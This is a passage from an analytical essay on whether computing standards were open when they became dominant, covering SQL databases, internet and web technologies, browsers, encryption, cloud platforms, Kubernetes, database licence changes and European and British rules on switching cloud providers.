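### Why programs could not move freely

A company that wrote its programs in SQL usually couldn't change database vendors easily, partly because the 1986 standard left out so much. The standard had types for numbers and character strings but not for dates, so a bank that needed to calculate the interest due between two dates had to use whatever date functions its vendor had invented. It also lacked referential integrity, a safeguard that would make the system reject, for example, an order from a customer who wasn't in the database. Critics complained about this and about the redundant ways of writing the same query. According to O'Reilly's *Evolution of the ANSI/ISO Standard*, the committee had known of such faults before publication and thought an imperfect standard was better than none.

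Even where the standard covered a subject, it often left details "implementor-defined", meaning that each vendor chose them, including the set of characters a system recognized and the negative number it returned when a command failed. A program that looked for one vendor's error number could misread another's. Vendors could also add any features they liked, and even give users an option to run standard commands in a nonstandard way, and still claim conformance. HCL Software's *Standard SQL*, a page of product documentation, attributes the early differences between versions partly to performance and partly to "competitive advantage".

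Later editions filled many of the gaps. The 1989 edition added referential integrity, and the 1992 edition was much larger. But vendors submitted their products for testing almost entirely at its lowest level, which was roughly the 1989 standard. Federal agencies could buy only products that passed these tests, but the testing ended in 1996. Gorman warned that year that vendors would respond by adding features that tied customers to their products. He surveyed the vendors in early 2001 and found that most were implementing the kinds of features in the new 1999 standard, but that the vast majority did not intend to implement them as the standard specified.

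Gorman had a stake in this as an officer of the committee. He had also predicted fewer vendors and higher prices. The number of vendors on the committee fell, though he did not claim that the end of testing caused this, and he could not find enough old price records to check the price prediction. His survey is reasonable evidence that the products diverged, but it doesn't show how much this cost customers.

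SQL's openness probably helped programmers more than it helped their employers. A programmer who had learned SQL on Oracle could soon be useful on DB2. A company that used Oracle was still locked in, especially if it had used Oracle's own language to write code that runs inside the database.

The core of the SQL interface scores as open for 1986. Each vendor's full interface scores as partly open, because the vendor documented its additions for customers but controlled them alone. The implementations were closed. Many companies still ran older kinds of database in 1986, so an analyst who counts all databases might choose a date around 1990 instead, but the scores would be the same.

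### The arrival of open code

Stonebraker started a successor to Ingres, called Postgres, at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. It has been in active development for more than 35 years, according to the project's website (PostgreSQL, 2026), but for the first several years it used a language descended from QUEL. It gained SQL support in the mid-1990s, and volunteers outside the university took over its development under the name PostgreSQL. A small Swedish company released MySQL at about the same time. MySQL's code was available early on with some restrictions, and the company adopted a standard open-source licence in 2000.

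The developers of both systems benefited from the open language because programmers already knew it, much as Torvalds had benefited from the open interface of Unix. But they also faced the portability problem, which made it much easier to get their systems adopted in new applications than to replace Oracle in existing ones.

Businesses were slow to trust open-source databases. In eWeek's *Oracle Eats the Database Market—Again*, from about 2006, an analyst at the research firm Gartner said the market had only really accepted them in the previous 12 to 18 months. Gartner expected an open-source product suitable for large companies to affect the revenues of the five biggest vendors within four to six years. Its example was Ingres, whose corporate owner had by then made the commercial code open source.

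PostgreSQL and MySQL both had open code, but a community of developers from many companies runs PostgreSQL, while MySQL has always had a single owner, which has been Oracle since it bought Sun Microsystems in 2010. ServerNews' *«Спасибо, Oracle!»* (2026) reports Stonebraker's view that Oracle's poor management of MySQL helped PostgreSQL spread worldwide, though he is hardly neutral, having created PostgreSQL's ancestor. *What was the turning point for Postgres?*, from PlanetScale, a company that hosts both systems, gives much of the credit to Heroku, a cloud service that made PostgreSQL easy to set up and sold it separately from 2011. PostgreSQL overtook MySQL in Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers in 2023, with 45.6 percent to MySQL's 41.1.

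### How far open databases have caught up

The longest series of figures comes from DB-Engines, a website that ranks database systems by popularity. Its score combines mentions on the web, Google searches, questions on technical forums, job advertisements, LinkedIn profiles and posts on X. It does not measure installations. The site suggests that popularity tends to rise before use does. If so, open systems gained ground in use somewhat later than the scores indicate. The scores could also understate the use of open systems. For example, SQLite, a small open database, is installed in most phones and web browsers, but few people search for it or advertise jobs that involve it.

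Open-source database systems rose from 35.5 percent of total popularity in early 2013 to 50.1 percent in January 2021, when they passed half for the first time, according to *Open source database management systems are now more popular than commercial offerings* (Gelbmann, 2021). The count includes systems whose source code people can download but whose licences are too restrictive to meet the usual definition of open source. One of these is MongoDB, whose owner changed the licence in 2018 to deter cloud companies from reselling it. Reclassifying MongoDB alone as commercial would put the open-source share back below half.

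The rise has also slowed. The open share had reached 46 percent by November 2016, when *Exploring the trend towards open source database management systems* (Gelbmann, 2016) called the trend apparently "unstoppable". The share rose about 4 points in the next four years. By January 2026 it was in the low to mid 50s, and Oracle still ranked first among individual systems, according to Linuxiac's *Oracle, MySQL, and SQL Server Remain the World’s Most Popular Databases* (2026).

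Most of the growth came from newer kinds of database that don't use the relational model. In 2021 open systems accounted for about 78 percent of the popularity of document databases, which store each record as a self-contained document. Gelbmann observed in 2016 that Oracle, Microsoft and IBM were not opening their core products. Open code gained mainly through new systems for new purposes rather than through closed systems opening up.

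Relational databases look less open than databases as a whole. HelloGitHub's *July 2026 Database Ranking* (2026), a copy of the DB-Engines scores, gives the two leading closed relational systems, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server, a total of 1,830 points. The two leading open ones, MySQL and PostgreSQL, total 1,533. Including the other relational systems in the top twenty widens the gap. By this measure, open relational databases had probably not overtaken closed ones 40 years after SQL standardized the category in 1986.

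The lag since 1986 depends heavily on what counts as opening:

| Event | Date | Years after the SQL standard |
|---|---|---|
| An open-source database supports SQL | Mid-1990s | About 10 |
| MySQL adopts a standard open-source licence | 2000 | 14 |
| Businesses begin to accept open-source databases, in Gartner's view | About 2005 | About 19 |
| Open systems pass half of all database popularity | January 2021 | 34 |
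| Leading open relational systems pass the closed ones in popularity | Not by July 2026 | More than 39 |

Suppliers of closed databases lead in revenue, as one would expect when their main competitor is free. The database market was worth $119.5 billion in 2024, according to Fintech News. Redgate's *What are the top database platforms in 2026?* (2026) reports that Gartner's ranking for 2025 has Amazon's cloud division first, followed by Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The ranking counts PostgreSQL only when a company sells it as part of a service, so it excludes a bank that runs its own free copy. Oracle led for eight years before dropping to third in 2019, while Amazon rose from seventh in 2013 to first by 2022. Amazon sells hosted versions of open databases as well as closed databases of its own, so some of the revenue in the ranking comes from open code.

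Surveys of programmers show the opposite. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 55.6 percent of respondents used PostgreSQL, about 15 percentage points more than MySQL, according to Pulse, a database support company. Stack Overflow's *Databases* (2026) shows that in the 2026 survey, 43.9 percent of the 12,061 people who answered the question wanted to work with PostgreSQL in the coming year, and 4.1 percent wanted to work with Oracle. Only 31.5 percent of those who had recently used Oracle wanted to keep using it, compared with 62.3 percent for PostgreSQL.

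The respondents are volunteers who use a programming website, and they may have little say over what a bank or an airline runs. Still, Oracle remains first in the popularity ranking even though so few programmers want to use it. Lock-in probably explains much of this, since companies that built their systems on Oracle decades ago still need people to maintain those systems.

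## Were internet and web technologies open when they became standard?

The internet connects separate computer networks, and the web and email are two of its uses. Loading a web page takes several technologies. The protocols TCP and IP carry data between the computers. A web server, a program on the site's computer, sends the page, and a browser on the reader's computer displays it. If the page asks for a credit card number, another protocol encrypts the traffic so that nobody along the way can read it. These technologies became standard at different times and on different terms.

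Internet and web technologies are the best evidence for the claim that the foundations of computing were open. Anyone could implement TCP/IP and the web's formats from early on, and the first popular web servers came with source code that users could change. But the leading browsers were closed for most of the web's first two decades, and until 2000 a patent kept Americans from freely using the usual method of encryption.

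### TCP/IP and the office networks

The Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each small packet of data and passes it from one network to the next. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the data back in order at the other end and resends whatever went missing. Neither depends on who made the computers. Researchers working for the US Defense Department designed both in the 1970s and published the specifications as Requests for Comments, a series of technical documents that anyone could read and use for free. The ARPANET, the department's research network, adopted TCP/IP in January 1983 so that it could exchange data with other networks, according to Lee, in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*

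That date applies only to research networks, since the ARPANET connected just a few hundred computers. Most offices with a network used a supplier's own protocols, and many did so well into the 1990s. IBM's SNA connected terminals to mainframes, DECnet connected Digital Equipment's minicomputers, and Novell's IPX let office PCs share files and printers. Many governments expected OSI, a formally standardized set of protocols, to replace them all.

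TCP/IP spread first among universities. By 1992 the main American research network, NSFNET, connected over 6,000 other networks, a third of them outside the United States, according to Living Internet's *Merit's History*. Offices mostly switched in the second half of the 1990s, when Windows included TCP/IP and their employees wanted the internet. Novell's office system could not run entirely on TCP/IP until 1998.

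The history therefore supports a different version of the claim for each kind of network. No closed protocol ever became the general standard for connecting one organization's network to another's, and TCP/IP was an open interface from the start. Inside offices, an open protocol replaced earlier closed ones, as in LeCun's story about servers.

The code was less open than the specifications. In the 1980s many sites got TCP/IP as part of Berkeley's version of Unix, which required an AT&T licence. Berkeley released the networking code separately, without that requirement, in 1989. By the time offices switched to TCP/IP, anyone could get open code for it for free, but most office computers ran Microsoft's closed version. Control over the protocols became more open over time. The Defense Department decided on ARPANET's 1983 switch to TCP/IP, but by the 1990s the protocols were being developed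 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose discussions anyone could join.

### What CERN gave up

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a way for scientists in different countries to share information. Its main components were HTML, a format for pages with links, and HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages.

On 30 April 1993, two CERN directors signed a document that gave up all of CERN's intellectual property rights in the web's code and granted permission "for anyone to use, duplicate, modify and redistribute it" (Dinmore, *30 years of a free and open Web*, 2023). The code consisted of a basic browser, a basic server and a library of shared routines (CERN Courier, *CERN's ultimate act of openness*, 2019). A company could put any of it in a closed product and owe CERN nothing. CERN was more careful with the next version, in 1994,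 keeping the copyright and using an open-source licence.

The directors said they wanted to encourage compatibility and common standards. CERN Courier traces the decision to CERN's founding Convention of 1953, which required the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Programmers could already write their own browsers and servers from the published descriptions of HTML and HTTP, so the document probably mattered most as an assurance that CERN would not start charging later.

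The web was already growing extremely fast when CERN gave it away. In January 1993 it made up 0.002 percent of the packets on the NSFNET, according to Lee. Its share then rose from 0.066 to 0.143 percent, apparently between April and May, in figures that Berners-Lee (1993) forwarded to a colleague in *Latest NSFnet trends*. *PS chart* (Wiggins, 1993) gives 0.276 percent for the next month. The web's share had therefore grown about thirtyfold in the three months before the declaration, and it roughly doubled in each of the two months after. These figures don't show the "immediate effect on the spread of the web" that CERN's own timeline attributes to the declaration. But the numbers are tiny, and a declaration like this could take a year or more to influence what people built.

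### Did fees kill Gopher?

Gopher's decline is usually cited as evidence that CERN's decision mattered, because Gopher carried far more traffic than the web in early 1993. A small team at the University of Minnesota released it in April 1991, according to Fortune (2016). A Gopher user chose a line from a menu and got either a document or another menu, possibly from a computer on another continent. The web put links inside documents, which gave authors more freedom but took more work to set up.

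The University of Minnesota's licence let people use, copy and modify Gopher without charge for noncommercial purposes. Commercial use required the university's permission, and in March 1993 Gopher users were discussing what that might cost. John Franks, a mathematician at Northwestern University, wrote to a Gopher discussion group that scholarly journals could not afford $5,000 a year plus 7.5 percent of their gross receipts. *FYI*, his message (Franks 1993), called the fees a golden opportunity for "the WWW people". Another user congratulated the Gopher team on killing its product before it got out the door. One of the developers had promised users that they would not see "another IPX".

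Many people still attribute Gopher's decline to the attempt to charge for it. Levine (2022), in *gopher broke, was "The Internet runs on Proposed Standards*, writes that "Gopher committed suicide" by trying to charge. *WWW packet count info and history* (Sanders, 1994) charts monthly traffic on the NSFNET, and the approximate figures below come from that chart.

| Month | Gopher, billions of packets | Web, billions of packets |
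|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| July 1993 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| January 1994 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| July 1994 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Gopher's traffic kept growing after the news about fees. It grew by more in the second half of 1993 than in the first, and it was still growing when the web overtook it in April 1994. The number of known Gopher servers peaked that month at 6,958, according to Minnesota Computing History's *Gopher Protocol*. Traffic began to shrink some months later, and in 1995 the university moved the Gopher team to other work.

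The chart is an imperfect measure of popularity. A web page with pictures takes more packets than a Gopher menu, so packet counts exaggerate the web's lead, as Lee notes. Web browsers could also display Gopher menus, so some of Gopher's growth came from people who had already switched to a web browser. Most importantly, universities produced much of the traffic and didn't have to pay, so their traffic is weak evidence about the companies and publishers that were deciding in 1993 which system to build on.

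The fees most likely hurt Gopher among those people, partly because the terms were misunderstood. In September 1993 the trade newspaper InfoWorld reported that anyone who built a Gopher server would have to pay. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, corrected this in a message titled *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD* (McCahill, 1993). The university charged only commercial sites that used its own server software, and several other servers were available free. Berners-Lee later recalled that even rumors of licensing "provoked a general re-evaluation" of Gopher.

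But a company that objected to the fees could have installed one of those other servers and stayed with Gopher. The team had also published the protocol in March 1993, so by the definitions used here Gopher's basic interface was open and only the code was restricted. Mosaic, a browser that appeared in early 1993 and showed pictures and text together, is the obvious candidate to explain why the people who left Gopher went to the web. Fortune credits better browsers and faster modems as well as the fees. The fees, Mosaic and CERN's declaration all came within a few months, so their effects can't be separated in the traffic data. Levine's verdict is too strong, though the fees probably hastened Gopher's decline.

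Gopher shows how easily users can leave a system before it becomes standard. Nobody had built a business on it, so a threat to charge fees was enough to make people reconsider. The university's Gopher software later moved to the GPL, an open-source licence, according to its Debian copyright notice. Most users had left long before then.

The web became the standard system for browsing information in 1994. If the comparison includes all uses of the internet, April 1995 is a better date, because the web then passed FTP, the older protocol for transferring files, in packets on the NSFNET. The web's formats and CERN's code were open on both dates. CERN was meanwhile giving up control to concentrate on building a new particle accelerator, and Berners-Lee was setting up a consortium at MIT to look after the web's standards.

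### Web servers

Most early sites preferred the server from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois to CERN's. Mosaic also came from NCSA. In a straw poll at a web conference in October 1994, 90 percent of the webmasters used NCSA's server, according to Cybercultural's *1995*. The NCSA and CERN servers were both free and came with source code.

NCSA's server fell behind after its main programmer left for Netscape, a new browser and server company. Webmasters had been fixing faults in their own copies, and in early 1995 some of them combined their patches and released the result as Apache. They could do this because they had the code and permission to change it, whereas customers of a closed server would have had to wait for the supplier to fix it.

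Netcraft, a British company, has tracked web server use since 1995 by contacting every website it can find and recording which server software each one runs. In August 1995 NCSA's server ran 57 percent of the sites, according to Netcraft's *Why do you need so many sites?* (1996), and a year later it ran 18 percent. Apache ran about 600 sites in August 1995. By April 1996 it led with 29 percent to NCSA's 26, as the Apache Group (1996) announced. In January 1998 Apache and programs derived from it passed half of all sites, according to the Apache Group's *APACHE WEBSERVER SERVES OVER HALF THE INTERNET* (1998).

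Web servers are the clearest case for version A, in which infrastructure was open when it became standard. NCSA's server, the first standard web server, was open, and so was Apache, which displaced it. Linux and PostgreSQL, by contrast, entered markets where closed products were well established.

Accounts of this history sometimes embellish it. Tim O'Reilly, whose company publishes programming books, writes that within a few years Apache was far and away the most popular server, while Netscape's server and Microsoft's IIS "were history". Netcraft's survey is a fair test of his statement because he once praised it for replacing analysts' guesses with measurements. Clark's *Apache* (1998) and Linux Today's *August 2007 Web Server Survey* (2007) relay some of the survey's results, and others come from Netcraft's *October 2007 Web Server Survey* (2007) and *July 2017 Web Server Survey* (2017).

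| Date | Sites counted | Apache | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | All | Over 33% | 5.5% |
| April 1998 | All | 47.9% | 21.8% |
| November 2005 | All | 71% | 20.2% |
| August 2007 | All | 48.4% | 34.2% |
| October 2007 | Active only | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| July 2017 | All | 17.8% | 53.2% |
| July 2017 | Active only | 45.2% | 7.5% |

O'Reilly is right about Apache and more or less right about Netscape, whose server's share peaked at 17 percent in March 1996 and was below 10 percent two years later. He is wrong about Microsoft, whose IIS server was within eight percentage points of Apache among active sites more than a decade after it appeared.

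Microsoft's 53 percent in 2017 is higher but means much less, because a few computers can serve millions of automatically generated sites that hardly anyone visits. Netcraft leaves these out of its count of active sites, and by that measure Microsoft's share had already collapsed. Even so, Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) found IIS on 5.7 percent of the computers serving the web, or about 847,000 machines.

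Apache has also declined, to 12.1 percent of active sites. Nginx, another open-source server, leads among all sites, while Cloudflare leads among active sites. Cloudflare is a company that receives visitors' requests on its own machines and passes them on to its customers' sites. Its customers rent this service and don't run the server software themselves.

### Browsers

Mosaic was the first browser that large numbers of people used, with 1,600 downloads a day by 1994. Its licence resembled Gopher's. Noncommercial users could use Mosaic for free, and NCSA gave out source code for the Unix version, but a company that wanted to sell a browser based on Mosaic had to buy a licence. Mosaic spread despite these terms, partly because anyone who disliked them could write a different browser for the same pages. Its success is another reason to doubt that fees alone ruined Gopher.

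Several of the programmers behind NCSA's Mosaic browser wrote a new browser, Navigator, at Netscape. Navigator was proprietary, and by 1995 it was the leading browser. Microsoft based the first Internet Explorer on code licensed from NCSA's commercial partner, then included the browser with Windows. Internet Explorer, which was also proprietary, overtook Navigator at the end of the 1990s and had more than 90 percent of users a few years later.

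Both companies also added their own commands to HTML. A site that used Microsoft's additions might work badly or not at all in another browser, and many businesses built internal systems that needed Explorer. The public part of HTML stayed open, so the interface scores as partly open at each browser's peak.

Netscape published its browser's source code in 1998, when it was already losing users. The Mozilla project took over the code and produced Firefox, which won many users after 2004 but never became the most used browser worldwide. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, did so in about 2012. Chrome was built with WebKit, an open-source engine (the part of a browser that turns HTML into a visible page) that Apple had developed from a volunteer project's work. In 2020, Microsoft rebuilt its own browser on Chrome's open code.

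An open browser engine became standard about 18 years after the web did. As with Android, Google publishes Chrome's base and adds closed parts of its own. But Firefox and Chrome could compete only because the web's main formats were public. A new browser could display most existing pages immediately, whereas customers had to rewrite their programs before they could switch to a new database.

### Encryption

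HTTP by itself sends everything in readable form, including passwords. Netscape designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) to fix this and built it into Navigator in the mid-1990s, when companies wanted to take payments online. The site's server sends the browser a public key, a number that anyone can use to encrypt a message but not to decrypt it. The browser makes up a secret, encrypts it with that key and sends it back. Only the server can recover the secret, and the two computers then use it to encrypt everything else they send each other.

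Netscape published the specification, so other companies could make compatible products. But the scrambling step normally used RSA, a method three MIT researchers invented in the 1970s, and MIT held an American patent on it. Until the patent expired in September 2000, anyone using RSA in a product in the United States needed a licence from the company that controlled the patent.

Open code did not remove the need for a patent licence. In 1995, two programmers in Australia, where the patent did not apply, wrote a free version of SSL that later became OpenSSL, which much of the web now uses. An American business could download that code and add it to Apache, which was also free, but still needed permission to run the result. Many bought a commercial server with the patent licence included. American export limits on strong encryption were a separate obstacle.

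The Internet Engineering Task Force took over SSL from Netscape, changed it slightly and published it in 1999 as Transport Layer Security (TLS). From then on no single company controlled the protocol, and after the RSA patent expired nobody needed a licence to use RSA.

By about 1996, SSL was the standard way to protect online payments, but it was only partly open. Shops and banks choosing how to protect payments in the 1990s had to do so under the patent, which makes 1996 a better adoption date than 2017. By about 2017, most web pages, including those that sold nothing, used encryption, and the protocol and the leading code were both open.

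### Scores by layer

| Layer | When it became standard | Interface | Implementation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Research networks, 1980s; offices, late 1990s | Open | Partly open: first tied to AT&T's licence, later a mix of open and closed code | Closed in 1983, open by the 1990s |
| Web formats and protocol | 1994 or 1995 | Open | Open | Partly open: moving from CERN to a consortium |
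| Web servers | NCSA, 1994; Apache, 1996 | Open | Open | Closed for NCSA, open for Apache |
| Mosaic | About 1994 | Open | Partly open: commercial distribution needed a licence | Closed |
| Navigator, then Internet Explorer | About 1995; about 2000 | Partly open: public formats with private additions | Closed | Closed |
| Chrome | About 2012 | Largely open | Open engine, closed Google additions | Partly open: Apple and Google shared the engine, Google ran the browser |
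| SSL | About 1996 | Partly open: published, but with a patent licence needed in the United States | Partly open: free code, under the same patent | Closed |

Only the web's formats and servers had both an open interface and open code on the adoption date. Wladawsky-Berger's statement that the infrastructures beneath the internet and the web "were all built on open source software" is therefore too broad, although it is closer to the truth here than for databases or desktop computers. Version C fits the internet as a whole better. The protocols and page formats were open, and companies were free to build closed products on them. Netscape and Microsoft did so almost at once, and for many years their users accessed the open protocols through closed browsers.

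## Were cloud platforms open when they became standard?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud platforms, which let companies rent computers, storage and databases in the provider's data centers instead of buying their own servers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched its first widely used services in 2006 and is still the largest provider.

The leading cloud platforms were closed when they became standard, even though they contained a lot of open code. Kubernetes, which many customers now use to run their software on those platforms, was open when it became standard.

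### Open code inside a closed service

Buyers of MS-DOS at least got a copy of the machine code. A cloud customer sends requests and gets back results, but the software stays on the provider's computers. Customers of hosted AI models are in the same position.

Amazon's rented computers originally ran on Linux and Xen, an open-source program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Amazon could modify both and keep its changes private. The GPL, the licence that covers Linux, requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to supply its source code, but a company that runs the copy on its own machines and sells only the results hasn't distributed it. Amazon also wrote its own software to assign machines to customers, control access and send bills, and it kept that software closed.

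### Amazon's storage interface

Amazon launched its Simple Storage Service, S3, in March 2006. S3 stores files of any kind as "objects" in named "buckets". A photo website, for example, saves a picture by sending a PUT command with the names of the bucket and the picture, and retrieves it with a GET command. Both commands travel over HTTP, the web's protocol. Amazon designed this interface alone and published instructions so that customers could write programs for it.

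Amazon's S3 interface became the de facto standard for object storage, a technology Amazon did not invent, according to TechTarget's *AWS storage changes the game inside, outside data centers*. A Gartner analyst told TechTarget that S3 "forced IT to look at redesigning their applications". Older programs were written for ordinary disks and folders. Companies that had rewritten their programs for S3 had little wish to rewrite them again for another supplier, so rival suppliers copied Amazon's commands. Heise's *20 Years of Amazon S3* lists MinIO, Ceph, Cloudflare R2, Wasabi and Backblaze B2 among the imitators. Some, such as Ceph, are open source.

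The copies aren't always exact. Some suppliers translate Amazon's commands into their own, and Architecting IT warns that such systems may not return the error codes or run at the speed that a program expects from S3. SQL users had the same trouble with error numbers.

Whether all this imitation made the interface open is a close call, but "partly open" is the fairest score. In practice anyone can implement the interface without asking or paying, but Amazon never gave formal, binding permission comparable to CERN's declaration about the web. DataCore, a storage company, calls S3 a de facto standard but "not a true standard", because Amazon owns the specification and only lets the industry use it. For years nobody knew whether copying an interface infringed copyright. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that Google had lawfully copied part of the interface of the Java programming language,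 but it did not decide whether copyright covers interfaces at all.

Amazon alone controls changes to S3. In January 2025 it changed its programming tools to add an integrity check to each upload by default. Some S3-compatible services rejected these uploads until they or their customers made adjustments.

Imitation also hasn't made cloud storage a low-margin business. AWS reports that the price of S3, its storage service, has fallen by about 85 percent since 2006, to slightly over 2 cents per gigabyte. Cheaper disks probably explain part of that fall. Heise cites analysts' reports that AWS as a whole has a profit margin of over 30 percent, and says S3 probably does too.

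### Why open clouds did not displace Amazon

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, released Eucalyptus in 2008, an open-source system that copied Amazon's commands so a company could run programs written for Amazon's cloud on its own machines. Amazon agreed in 2012 to help keep the two compatible, which suggests it did not see Eucalyptus as much of a threat. Hewlett-Packard bought the company behind Eucalyptus in 2014, and the project later faded.

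NASA and the hosting company Rackspace started a more ambitious project, OpenStack, in 2010. It had open code and its own published interface. In 2012, a foundation supported by many large technology companies took control of the project. OpenStack was therefore more open than Amazon's platform in every respect scored here.

OpenStack still did not catch up with AWS. Around 2015, Gartner estimated that AWS had ten times the capacity of its 14 competitors combined, according to Tech Monitor. Hewlett-Packard closed its OpenStack-based public cloud in January 2016. AWS now has about 28 percent of the world market, Microsoft's Azure 21 percent and Google 14 percent (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). None of the three uses OpenStack as its main platform.

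The most likely reason is that the software was only a small part of what customers were paying for. A company that installed OpenStack still had to buy machines, keep some spare for busy days and hire engineers who understood a complicated system, while Amazon's customers could rent a machine for an hour. Linux had displaced Unix partly because any buyer could install it on a cheap computer, but a cloud platform also needed a data centre. A hosting company could buy the machines and rent them out with OpenStack, but then it had to match Amazon's spending.

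Market shares for rented computing understate OpenStack's use because they leave out organizations that run it for themselves, such as CERN and many telephone companies. OpenStack found a lasting use in private data centres, but it never became the standard for renting computers.

### Kubernetes

Programmers often pack a program into a container, a bundle of everything the program needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. A large website may run thousands of containers. Kubernetes assigns them to machines, restarts any that fail and adds copies when traffic rises.

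Google had run its own services this way for about a decade with an internal system called Borg. In 2014 it released Kubernetes, a new open-source program that drew on that experience. In 2015 it gave the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a new organization within the Linux Foundation whose members included many of Google's competitors.

Google had good commercial reasons for this. It was far behind Amazon in cloud computing, and customers who relied on Amazon's own tools were unlikely to move. Customers who used Kubernetes instead could move to Google more easily, and Google sold a hosted version run by the people who had designed the program. Kubernetes would have been much less attractive if Google had kept control of it, because few customers would trade dependence on Amazon for dependence on Google. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) uses Kubernetes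 as an example of successful open collaboration, but adds that what looks like a "spontaneous gift economy" often relies on company sponsorship and paid staff.

Late 2017 is a reasonable date for when Kubernetes became standard. Docker, which made a competing program, added support for it that autumn, and Amazon and Microsoft announced hosted versions. The interface and code were already open, and a foundation with many members controlled the project, though Google's engineers still did a large share of the work. Its main competitors, Docker Swarm and Apache Mesos, were also open source, so Kubernetes did not have to displace a closed standard.

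| System | When it became standard | Interface | Implementation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's S3 | By the early 2010s | Partly open: published and free to copy, but with no formal permission | Closed | Closed |
| Amazon's cloud as a whole | By the early 2010s | Partly open: documented for customers | Closed, with open components inside | Closed |
| Kubernetes | About 2017 | Open | Open | Open |

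Kubernetes is the best recent example supporting version A of the historical claim, but it became standard on top of closed platforms and did not make them interchangeable. A company can move its containers from Amazon to Google with modest changes, but it also has to move its data and replace any Amazon databases and login controls it used. Amazon also earns money by hosting Kubernetes.

### Database companies change their licences

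Cloud companies can also run an open-source database on their own machines and sell access to it, and the company that developed the database may get nothing. The database developers MongoDB, Elastic and Redis responded by restricting their licences.

MongoDB originally used the AGPL, a version of the GPL written for network services. Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source code. *The Open Source Licenses of Popular DBMSs* (Weckner, 2023) explains the gap that MongoDB complained about. A cloud company could put its own closed software in front of the unmodified database and sell the combination, and the AGPL would not require it to publish that software.

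In 2018 MongoDB wrote a stricter licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). A company that sells the database as a service under the SSPL must publish the source code of everything it uses to provide the service, including its monitoring, backup and hosting software. Amazon would have had to publish the source code of much of its platform to offer such a service. MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence but withdrew the request in 2019. Critics objected that the SSPL placed conditions on other software and made hosting much harder than other kinds of business.

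Amazon had already got round MongoDB's licence in January 2019 by launching DocumentDB, a closed database that accepts MongoDB's commands. The licence covered MongoDB's code, so it could not stop Amazon from copying the interface, as other companies had copied the interface of Amazon's S3.

Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, had let anyone host its main code under the permissive Apache licence. It accused Amazon of misusing its trademark by selling an "Amazon Elasticsearch Service" and implying that the two companies were working together. In 2021 Elastic switched to a choice of the SSPL or its own licence, which bans offering the software as a hosted service. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and developed it separately as OpenSearch. Redis, whose database keeps data in memory for speed, made a similar change in March 2024. Within days the Linux Foundation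 announced Valkey, which continues the last open version and is backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle.

Elastic added the AGPL as a licence option in 2024 and Redis did the same in 2025, so current versions of both are open source again. Neither company returned to its original, more permissive terms. MongoDB, which had abandoned the AGPL as too weak, has kept the SSPL. By the time Elastic and Redis added the AGPL, the largest cloud companies had their own versions, so the restrictions were probably losing Elastic and Redis goodwill without bringing in much money from hosting.

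Weckner had suggested that restrictive licences might make room for competing databases. Competitors did appear, but the cloud companies backed the most important ones. Users of Redis and Elasticsearch always had an open version because nobody could withdraw the permissions on the old code. But they had no say over new versions, since one company controlled each project.

### Rules on switching

Regulators in Europe and Britain have tried to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. At first they focused largely on egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their systems.

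The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Act lets providers recover the direct costs of a switch until 12 January 2027, when switching charges must end. Customers will still pay ordinary service fees and their own moving costs, and providers can still charge for data transfers when a customer uses two clouds in parallel. The Act also requires providers of many higher-level services, such as hosted databases, to offer open interfaces free of charge to customers and to the provider a customer is moving to. This legal right to the interfaces goes further than Amazon's toleration of S3's imitators.

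National authorities are still working out how to apply the Act. The Dutch regulator's 52-page draft guidance includes 28 questions for checking contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so some of the rules may change.

Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the end of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address providers' bundling of their products. The European Commission's findings support part of their argument. On 8 December 2026 it made AWS and Azure the first cloud services subject to the Digital Markets Act, a law for very large platforms. The Commission blames "proprietary technical features in particular" for the difficulty of switching (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's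 cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Kirkwood notes that the law requires continuous data portability, but that few of its other provisions were written with cloud services in mind. The Commission is still investigating how well the law suits cloud services.

Britain has relied more on persuasion. In July 2025, an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services, and that egress fees and technical barriers limited customers' choice. It recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules for both companies' cloud businesses. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to prioritize those investigations and accepted voluntary commitments instead.

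By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers moving their data elsewhere and had begun connecting their data centres directly to competitors', according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA still wanted it to be easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them. In November it asked developers about their use of Kubernetes and access controls, with replies due on 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation. A separate decision on Microsoft's business software, including how Microsoft licenses it to competing clouds, is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

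### Developers and users

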